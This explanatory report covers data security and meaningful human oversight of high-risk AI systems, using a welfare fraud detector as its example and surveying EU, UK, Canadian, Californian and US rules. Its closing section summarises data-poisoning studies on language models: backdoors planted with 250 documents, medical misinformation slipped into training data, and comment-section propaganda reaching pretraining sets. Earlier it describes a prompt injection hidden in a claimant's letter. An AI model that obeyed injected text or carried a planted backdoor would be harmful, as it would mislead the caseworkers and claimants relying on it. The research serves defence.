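# Data Security and Meaningful Human Intervention in High-Risk AI Systems

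## Key terms: high-risk systems, data pipelines and human oversight

A high-risk AI system is one whose errors can seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, employers to sort job applicants, banks to grant or refuse loans, and welfare offices to select claims for investigation. Regulators expect two safeguards while such a system runs. Data security protects the data the system learns from and acts on against theft, tampering and decay. Human oversight makes a person responsible for noticing the system's mistakes and overriding or stopping it, and ideally gives them the means to do so. Computer scientists, lawyers and psychologists developed these terms largely separately, and several of the main ones, especially "human in the loop", now mean different things to different people.

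### What makes a system high-risk

EU law defines high-risk AI systems by listing uses. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) offers a more general test in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), based on how probable, severe and reversible a harm is. An online shop's system for recommending groceries scores low on severity even if it is often wrong, because the customer still decides what to buy. The PDPC sees no need for a person to supervise such a system.

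Three other systems, by contrast, are high-risk. A tumour detector marks suspicious regions on a medical scan. A missed tumour delays treatment, and a false alarm can send a healthy patient for a biopsy. A CV ranker orders job applicants so that a recruiter reads only the highest-ranked applications, and the applicants ranked lowest lose a chance of work and seldom learn why. A welfare fraud detector scores benefit claims for signs of fraud, and a wrongly high score can lead to an investigation and the loss of the money someone lives on. Whether a system is high-risk has little to do with how sophisticated its software is. Much the same ranking method could order groceries or job applicants, but only ranking applicants is high-risk.

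Such a system usually involves two organisations. The provider develops it and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer uses it in its own work. The person who oversees the system normally works for the deployer, but the provider designs the screen and controls that person uses.

### One detector, from application form to log

The City of Amsterdam describes Smart Check, a fraud detection model with 15 data points, in the Dutch register of government algorithms. The city trained the model on historical data to pick out benefit applications for closer investigation, and an employee then checked the output. The data pipeline of a system like this is the path that data takes from collection through storage, training and live input to the system's output and logs.

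The path begins when a claimant fills in a form about income, rent and household. A caseworker adds notes from an interview, and the tax office sends earnings records. The welfare office stores all this in a database. To train the model, developers take several thousand old cases that investigators checked for fraud, and fit a formula that relates the data in each file to what the investigators found. When a new claim arrives, the system pulls the claimant's current records and computes a score, say from 0 to 100, with anything above 80 marked as suspicious. The log keeps the inputs, the score and what the caseworker did about it. Developers later use the log to retrain the model, so mistakes recorded there can end up in the training data.

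| Stage | Theft | Alteration | Staleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | An outsider intercepts uploaded payslips | A claimant forges a payslip | The form describes a job that ended last week |
| Storage | An employee copies the database | An intruder edits an income field | Nobody records that a partner has moved out |
| Training | An attacker extracts old case details from the finished model | An insider relabels honest cases as fraud | The old cases predate a change in the benefit rules |
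| Live input | An eavesdropper taps the tax office's feed | An attacker swaps two people's earnings | The feed runs a year behind |
| Output | A score reaches a claimant's landlord | A clerk lowers a friend's score | A score stays on file after the claimant's income changes |
| Logs | A leak exposes claimants and reviewers together | An intruder deletes the traces of an attack | Entries describe a model the city has since replaced |

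Relabelling the old cases is an example of data poisoning, which means deliberately altering data so that a system trained on it, or consulting it, behaves wrongly. If the office also uses a language model to summarise claimants' letters, a letter can contain a prompt injection, which is text placed so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, a line in white type, invisible to the caseworker, might tell the model to describe the claim as unremarkable. The main defence against unnoticed changes to data is provenance, a record of where the data came from and who changed it.

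Security engineers classify such failures by which of three properties has been lost. Confidentiality means only people with permission can read the claimants' data. Integrity means the data stays as its legitimate sources recorded it unless an authorised person changes it. Availability means the office can use the data and the system when it needs them. An office that cannot reach the tax feed on the day before payments go out has lost availability, even if no one has stolen or altered any records.

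Outdated data does not fit this scheme well. An income record from two years ago can be private, intact and available but wrong. The same problem affects whole populations through data drift, which occurs when live data changes over time and no longer matches the data the system was built on. For example, rents rise, a factory closes or parliament changes the benefit rules, but the formula still applies the patterns of an earlier year.

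Integrity also does not guarantee that the data was good to begin with. According to Global Voices' *If on welfare, better learn Dutch and be a man* (2023), Rotterdam's fraud scoring counted limited Dutch against claimants, as well as appearing shy to the social worker. A database can preserve a caseworker's hasty impression without altering it. Amsterdam tried hard to avoid biased results. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of a joint press investigation, the city found bias in testing and revised the model, then scrapped the system after a live pilot again showed bias, including against women. The summary mentions no tampering. People examining the results helped those women in a way that better security would not have.

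### In, on and over the loop

An overseer is a person assigned to watch an AI system and intervene when needed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) requires the assignment to be deliberate, so someone who happens to be near the system does not count. The overseer's basic tool is the override, any act by which a person disregards, changes, reverses or stops what the system does.

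How much depends on the human overseer varies with the arrangement, which the usual labels (in, on or over "the loop") describe only vaguely, by where the person stands. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose looking at cause and effect instead, by asking what happens if the person does nothing.

With a human in the loop, no output takes effect until a person approves it. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate. In the welfare office, a case with a score of 91 waits in a caseworker's queue until she reviews it, and an investigation opens only if she clicks "approve".

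With a human on the loop, the system acts without waiting for approval, while a person monitors it and can step in. In this setup, a score of 91 automatically opens an investigation after two days unless the caseworker cancels it from her dashboard, so the letters go out even if she is on holiday.

With a human over the loop, people set the system's goals and limits and review its results in aggregate, but no one watches individual cases. City officials might fix the threshold at 80, cap the number of investigations each month and compare, every quarter, the kinds of people the system selected. Unless they step in, the system completes each case under the existing settings. A wrongly accused claimant may appear only as one case in a quarterly total. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, identify late detection of individual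 harm as the drawback of this arrangement.

An influential scale of automation levels from 2000 puts the gate ("the computer acts if the human approves") at level 5 and the switch ("the human has a limited time to veto") at level 6. If the person does not respond, the computer does nothing at level 5 but acts at level 6. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role differs in kind between the two levels, although the scale presents the difference as a small one of degree.

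Their test also shows that one system can operate with different degrees of human oversight at once. The caseworker who approves every investigation sees only claims with high scores. Claims with low scores pass without review, so she never sees a fraud that the detector misses, and a city that advertises a human in the loop is describing only some of its decisions. Oversight is harder still with an AI agent, an AI system that carries out many steps by itself with tools such as files, email or payments. An agent might request bank records, write to the claimant and suspend the payment, and Darapaneni and colleagues consider it impossible for a person to approve every action over a long task. They would require approval for certain classes of action, and suspending a payment is an obvious candidate.

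Official usage is less consistent. The PDPC treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as synonyms, while the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* use "human-in-command" as the third category. Baum and Laux have no separate third category. They count limits set in advance and reviews held afterwards as forms of being on the loop, but acknowledge that neither can change a decision already in effect.

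### Where the loop came from

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the person was an operator who had to keep an automated system from doing harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential acts. Baum and Laux note that the distinction between "in the loop" and "on the loop" bears on whether a use of force is lawful in this context. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, gives the pistol as an example of a weapon that needs a human to complete the loop, since it does nothing until somebody pulls the trigger. In machine learning, the person is often a teacher whom the system repeatedly asks to label the examples it is least certain about. A supplier who promises a human in the loop could mean any of these three roles, including a teacher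 who may never see a live decision.

The image of a human in the loop is older than its current uses. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, identify a diagram of remotely supervised machines by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his colleagues as perhaps one of the earliest examples. In the diagram, a sensor feeds a controller, the controller drives a motor, the sensor registers the result, and an extended circuit connects a human supervisor. Information flows to the supervisor, who sends instructions back. Wilson and colleagues object that a decision system has no such return path, and that the metaphor slips into the everyday sense of keeping a colleague "in the loop", which means informing her without expecting her to act. They call the result humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing.

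The objection seems right for a single welfare claim, because the detector produces a score and gets no feedback on it. Over a year, the detector does get feedback, because investigators' findings are added to its training data. That feedback is used to train the model and does not help the claimants whose cases supplied it.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Meaningful human intervention is involvement by a person with the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. Requiring a person's approval does not guarantee it. The reviewer may have too little time to examine each case, or may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Baum and Laux do not consider someone who clicks "approve" on everything to be an overseer, even if no decision can take effect without her.

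*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the most exact account of what a human overseer needs. It takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and sets out four conditions a person must meet to do this reliably. Real cases of failed oversight are easy to find, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU institutions' handling of personal data, collects several in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

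*Causal power* is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. When Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to tell what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which action would help. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories. Advisers could formally override the assigned category, but the EDPS reports that the way the system presented it made it hard to judge whether it suited the person.

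*Self-control* means that the overseer can decide what to do and then do it, which requires her to be awake and paying attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander.

*Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients by matching income records, many employees passed on debt notices without proper review while management set volume targets. The EDPS classifies this as a problem of intentions. One could equally say that the targets took away the time to check, and real failures will often fit more than one category.

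Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. An organisation that withholds any of these therefore cannot fairly blame the overseer afterwards. Sterz and colleagues do not list competence as a separate condition because it works through the other three. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree but do not say how much is enough in a given setting, which makes rules harder to write and enforce.

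The EDPS has since applied similar ideas to office practice. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks whether the overseer's job description mentions overriding, whether she has a maximum workload per shift, and whether she can halt the entire system without fear of reprisal. Halting helps only if the system has a safe state, a condition in which a stopped system causes no further harm. A car at motorway speed reaches a safe state only once it has pulled over. The fraud detector can easily be stopped safely if payments continue while staff select cases by hand. If the office requires a score before making each payment, stopping the detector leaves thousands of people without rent money.

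### Why each safeguard needs the other

The caseworker never observes fraud directly and relies on what her screen shows. Suppose an intruder adds a second job to a claimant's income record, and the score rises to 91. The caseworker, properly sceptical, opens the file to see whether the score makes sense, finds the second job and approves the investigation. She is alert, means well and has the power to refuse, but her epistemic access has failed without any sign of it, and her review makes the error look better founded.

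Mitchell and colleagues write that a human in the loop is a solution only if she can "independently see into the loop", and Baum and Laux likewise ask for judgement at least partly independent of the system. In the welfare office, an independent check could be as simple as telephoning the supposed employer. A provenance record would also help if it showed that the second job was added at three in the morning from an unrecognised account.

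Data security also depends on the overseer. Gaube and colleagues include spotting malicious manipulation among her tasks, and some manipulation is hard to catch any other way. A forged payslip submitted through the proper form breaks no access rule, but a caseworker who knows the employer may notice that it looks odd. The overseer also produces data, because her approvals are logged. If developers train the next model on those approvals, it will learn from the careless ones too.

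The two safeguards can also conflict. An overseer needs a lot of personal information about a claimant to judge a case, but each additional person with access to the file increases the risk of a leak. The EDPS checklist suggests masking sensitive data that the review does not strictly need. But if an office hides names and birth dates, its caseworker may be unable to tell that the second job belongs to somebody else.

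## What laws require on data security and human intervention

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024 and was amended in July 2026, has the most detailed rules on both data security and human intervention. Older data protection law gives individuals a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. Britain, Canada, California and the US Defense Department have their own rules. The main difference among all these rules is whether a person must make the decision or only be able to stop it.

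### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to be a safety component of a product that falls under the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside assessment. The second is to have one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of the first, and CV-sorting and credit scoring as examples of the second. A welfare office's fraud detector falls under Annex III if the office uses it to decide who is eligible for benefits, or to cut or reclaim them.

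The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. The duties described below are not binding until those dates. The 2024 text also exempts systems already in use unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

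Adding a human reviewer does not by itself exempt a system from the Act's high-risk rules. The Act exempts some listed systems, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but never one that profiles people, as a fraud detector does. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026. Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that under the draft, a provider cannot claim the exemption based on human oversight alone, because oversight does not change what the system is for. Human involvement can still help to show that the system's task is narrow. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, an economic model of liability for oversight, reads the draft as denying the exemption only to systems whose overseer cannot overturn the output. If the reason is the one Hogan Lovells gives, oversight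 alone would not qualify a system for the exemption, however effective the overseer.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are due for another round of feedback before adoption. Even the adopted version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Adoption is planned for the end of 2026 (EU AI Regulation Decoded, 2026). Separate guidelines on what providers and deployers must do will come later.

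### Data, security and logs

Article 10 covers the data a provider uses to build and test a system. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires this data to suit the system's purpose, to reflect well enough the people on whom the deployer will use the system, and to be as complete and accurate as the provider can make it. The provider's data management must cover where the data came from, how staff labelled and cleaned it, what the developers assume it measures, and whether it contains biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination. The developers' assumptions matter a good deal for a fraud detector, because they may treat old investigation files as a record of all fraud when the files record fraud only where investigators looked for it.

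Testing for bias against an ethnic minority usually requires data on ethnicity, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally forbids organisations to process. The 2024 Act let providers of high-risk systems process it for this purpose under strict conditions. The Omnibus moved that permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the organisation must first consider synthetic or non-sensitive data, and must then pseudonymise the records, control access, limit onward sharing and delete the data in good time. These rules address the conflict between checking a system and keeping its data private only for bias testing, and do not settle how much of a claimant's file a caseworker should see.

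Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Where appropriate, safeguards must prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with ready-made components used in training, attacks on confidentiality, and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The last category seems broad enough to include a prompt injection hidden in a claimant's letter. The article covers insiders less clearly. An employee who relabels honest cases as fraud in the training data is poisoning it, whoever employs them. But a clerk who lowers a friend's score after the system has produced it is not obviously a third party and has not touched the training data.

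Article 15 also covers ordinary faults. Systems that keep learning in use need protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This would apply to a detector that retrains on its caseworkers' approvals. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets both robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to performance, and identifies legal shortcomings in the article. One difficulty is that the article requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" and to reach an "appropriate" level of security, but neither phrase gives inspectors anything to measure.

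Some providers will meet the security requirement through the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) restates the Act's rule that a high-risk system that meets those requirements also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them.

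Once the system is running, the deployer takes on part of the responsibility. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it must ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, but only to the extent that it controls that data. The article does not require the data to be correct or up to date. Suppose the tax office's earnings feed runs a year behind. The welfare office can say that it does not control the feed, and the provider can say that Article 10 covers only the data used for development. Article 15's general requirement of consistent accuracy might still make the provider responsible, but a claimant with an outdated income record would struggle to show whose duty it was to notice.

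artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor the system's operation. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, the log must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the match. This minimum does not apply to the fraud detector, so a welfare office could keep a lawful log that lacks the information needed to work out how often its caseworkers disagreed with the score.

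### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five abilities that the system must give its overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate".

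| Point in Article 14(4) | The overseer must be able to | In the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The caseworker knows that the detector misjudges seasonal workers, and notices when suspicious cases double overnight |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Her training warns her that she may trust a high score too readily |
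| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 91 does not mean a 91% chance of fraud |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She closes a case with a score of 91 without opening an investigation |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She switches the detector off, and benefit payments continue |

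Of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed, the list covers causal power well, in points (d) and (e), and epistemic access fairly well, in points (a) and (c). It is weaker on the overseer's state of mind. Point (b) calls for awareness of automation bias, but a person can be aware of a bias and still have it. The list does not address whether the overseer wants to reduce the risk or whether her managers would prefer that she not do so.

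Article 26 fills part of the gap by requiring the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Neither article mentions time. A caseworker who has ninety seconds for each file might have every ability in the table on paper, and her union would have to argue that support includes enough time to read. Under the Omnibus, providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff in general understand AI, only to take measures that support such understanding. The stricter requirement for assigned overseers is separate.

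For most systems, Article 14 does not specify whether the overseer must be in or on the loop. An office could let the detector open investigations automatically, provided a caseworker could cancel them. For remote biometric identification, however, Article 14(5) bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. A stadium whose cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans could not turn the visitor away if only one guard had confirmed the match.

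The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match can do the most damage in these settings. When police use such a system on recorded material, Article 26 still forbids them from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on its output, and targeted searches for suspects generally need authorisation from a judge or a comparable authority within 48 hours.

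Deployers must also suspend a system when they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or rights, and must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring someone to press the stop button. An office whose detector has no safe state could comply only by delaying people's benefits.

### The missing technical standards

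Technical standards were meant to define what words such as "appropriate" require in practice. A provider that follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament timeline, they missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. The Omnibus gives the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

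The first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management in organisations that provide AI, came out in October 2026. The others were still in development then, including EN 18229-1 on logging, transparency and human oversight, and EN 18282 on cybersecurity. A provider designing an override today therefore has the five abilities in Article 14 to work from, but no official specification of how quickly a stop button must work or how to test whether a reviewer can interpret a score.

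### The GDPR's right to human intervention

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

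Whether the rule applies depends on the word "solely". If a bank employee glances at a computed credit score and then refuses the loan, the bank can say that a human decided. The Court of Justice considered a version of this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A bank had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and said that it only supplied information, which its clients used to make their own decisions.

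The Court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have no claim against the agency, and the lender could not explain a score it had not computed. The ruling gives more weight to how much the score determined the decision than to whether a person signed it.

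The Court set no figure for "strongly" and left the facts to national judges. A welfare office whose caseworkers approve 98% of the investigations that a detector proposes looks vulnerable to a legal challenge, but its lawyers could answer that the detector had found the right cases and that an investigation is less serious than a refused loan. The right to human intervention also has a limit that the AI Act's oversight duty does not, because a person normally invokes it after the decision and so must know that the decision was automated and have the energy to challenge it.

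The July 2026 Omnibus amended the AI Act and two regulations on aviation and machinery, but did not change Article 22. A separate proposal from November 2025 would rewrite the article as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed, and would let an organisation rely on contractual necessity even if a human could have taken the same decision. A timeline on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, lists a February 2026 compromise text on the GDPR part of that package. If the change became law, a bank could more easily defend a fully automated refusal, but the applicant would keep the right to have a person look at it afterwards.

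### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

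The new law is stricter than the old one about token human review but allows more automation. Organisations may generally make significant decisions without human involvement, unless they use specially protected data such as health records, for which tight restrictions remain. When they do, they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. An organisation that can show meaningful human involvement from the start is exempt from these duties. Organisations therefore have an incentive to overstate their reviewers' influence.

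Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed this problem in a report of 14 September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's conclusion that putting a person in the loop does not by itself amount to "meaningful human involvement or intervention". The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. It also recommends an AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent statutory oversight body, but none of the committee's proposals is law.

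Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that a reviewer's independent view is of little use without the permission and time to act on it. The person affected also needs notice that AI played a part, reasons that explain the individual case, and an effective way to challenge the decision. On this view, giving a caseworker excellent controls is not enough, because the claimant may know about an error long before the caseworker does.

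### Canada, California and the Pentagon

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, comes closest to requiring that a person make the decision. A department completes an impact assessment that places its system on one of four levels, based on how serious and how reversible the effects are. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at defined points and a human must make the final decision. A June 2025 revision gave departments a year to bring their older systems into compliance. The directive is less clear about how well people must decide than about who decides, since an official who agrees with every recommendation is still making the final decision.

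California regulates private businesses and defines human involvement more precisely than the EU does. Its privacy agency's rules on automated decision-making took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They don't apply if a human involved in the decision knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who reads only the system's ranking of applicants, and not their CVs, would fail this test. The business would then have to notify applicants in advance, explain the technology's role on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. It can often avoid offering the opt-out by letting applicants appeal to a person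 who can overturn the result.

The AI Act does not cover weapons used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a human to approve each target, though people often read it that way. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. It allows such weapons subject to testing and, in most cases, review by senior officials before development and again before fielding. The required human judgment may consist of deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate the weapon.

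The directive links data security and human intervention more closely than most civilian rules do. It requires protection against tampering and cyberattack, as well as controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching it on and off. An operator who relies on a status display has good reason to want it both secure and easy to understand.

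### Whether anyone can enforce these duties

The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaching its duties on high-risk systems, but breaches are difficult to prove. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that a regulator can see whether an organisation assigned and trained an overseer, but not whether that person is really able to overrule the system. An overseer's ability to do so also tends to fade when the system works well, because they rarely need to use it. Green, a critic of oversight laws, goes further and argues that these laws often require people to do things they cannot do reliably.

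Bauer suggests a contractual remedy in which the provider promises to pay its client if the human backup fails. A provider without a working backup would find this promise too expensive. But if a failure costs the client €10,000 and the client can prove it only half the time, the provider must promise €20,000 for the client to break even on average, and courts in some countries may refuse to enforce a payment so far above the actual loss. In Bauer's model, failures are even harder to prove when the checker relies on the same underlying AI model as the system, since the two tend to make the same mistakes. The argument also depends on courts accepting that maintaining human skill is an interest worth protecting, and Bauer knows of no court that has done so. The remedy would do little for a welfare claimant, who has no contract with the provider.

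In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic, and applied Article 22 of the GDPR. The judges did not need to measure anyone's ability to override an algorithm, because they expected Uber to show what its reviewers had done and it could not. A regulator could likewise ask for override records or the results of tests with deliberately wrong outputs. This works only if organisations have to keep such evidence, and for most systems Article 12 of the AI Act does not clearly require it.

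Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, considered retaining overall accountability more important than keeping a human in the loop. This approach is appealing in banking because a system may process far more transactions than any employee could read. It also keeps a bank from blaming a junior reviewer who had no real power over the result.

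The AI Act already goes some way towards this position. A bank that complies with the EU's rules on internal governance in finance counts as having met Article 26's duty to monitor its high-risk systems, but it must still assign a competent person to oversee its credit scoring. Accountability gives the bank's directors a reason to care about the error rate over a year. The oversight requirement is still worth keeping because an applicant whose file contains someone else's debts needs a person who can open that file and correct the decision within the week.

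## Experiments on corrupting an AI system's data

Article 15 of the AI Act requires protection against data poisoning and manipulated inputs. Researchers have measured how much an attacker would need to succeed with either. Most of their recent experiments target language models rather than scoring formulas like the fraud detector, partly because language models are trained on text that anyone can publish. Developers first pretrain such a model to predict text from a very large collection, mostly web pages, and then fine-tune it for a task with far fewer examples. Once in use, the model also processes documents, emails or web pages that were not in its training data. An attacker can tamper with the data at any of these stages.

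### 250 documents in the pretraining text

A common aim is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. The model behaves normally otherwise, so ordinary tests tend to miss the backdoor.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger models received proportionally more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They then compared the perplexity of each model's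 output, a measure of how improbable the text is, with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 already meant visibly degraded writing.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team also tested a different backdoor, which made an existing model switch from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

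Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, 0.1% in one well-known experiment. For a large model, that percentage is far more text than 250 poisoned documents, which came to 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at an average of 1,680 each.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
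| Share taken up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed if the attack took a fixed 0.0035% | 250 | About 5,400 |
| Documents needed if the attack took a fixed 0.1% | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |

Collecting more text does not protect a developer, because an attack needs a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed percentage of the text. If it needed a fixed percentage, an attacker would have to write 20 times as many documents when the developer collected 20 times as much text. The extra text probably increases the risk, because it comes from more websites where an attacker could plant documents.

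However, making a model produce gibberish is a crude goal, and Anthropic's account of the study leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly notes that producing nonsense with 250 documents does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Anthropic also points out that attackers find it harder to get documents into the training set than to write them. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

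### Medical misinformation without a trigger

An attacker can make a model spread falsehoods without using a trigger. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* article, described in a short AHRQ PSNet entry, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical claims in a popular training collection called the Pile. According to TechSpot, the New York University team picked 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, then replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields with plausible misinformation written by a language model. The resulting models gave more wrong answers on the targeted topics and more harmful answers on medical subjects that the researchers had not targeted.

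The team then reduced the share of misinformation in the training data to 0.001%, and over 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often an unpoisoned model errs, since any training data taken from the open web includes some bad medical advice. NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, does report a significantly greater risk of medical harm at this level of misinformation.

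The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on all five standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by these scores would have had no reason to reject a poisoned one.

The researchers estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100 to write. This estimate assumes that the attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, 0.001%, which is 20 million tokens, or 500 per article. If misinformation attacks also required only a fixed number of documents, far fewer articles might be enough. But the figure of 250 documents for trigger-phrase attacks can't be assumed to hold for misinformation. A trigger phrase is rare, so the model learns what follows it only from the poisoned documents, whereas a model trained on a false claim about a common drug also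 learns from every accurate page about that drug.

### From a web page into a finished model

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely text planted in public comment sections is to reach a training set. To avoid harming real websites, they inserted their text into saved copies of pages and ran the copies through the same kind of software that developers use to extract and filter training text.

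About 3.4% of the 181,857 pages Graf and colleagues scanned had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, or roughly one page in 750. To get 250 documents into the final collection, an attacker would have to try nearly 200,000 pages. The researchers estimate a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. Spam filters on the sites might remove many of the comments first, so the real number could well be higher.

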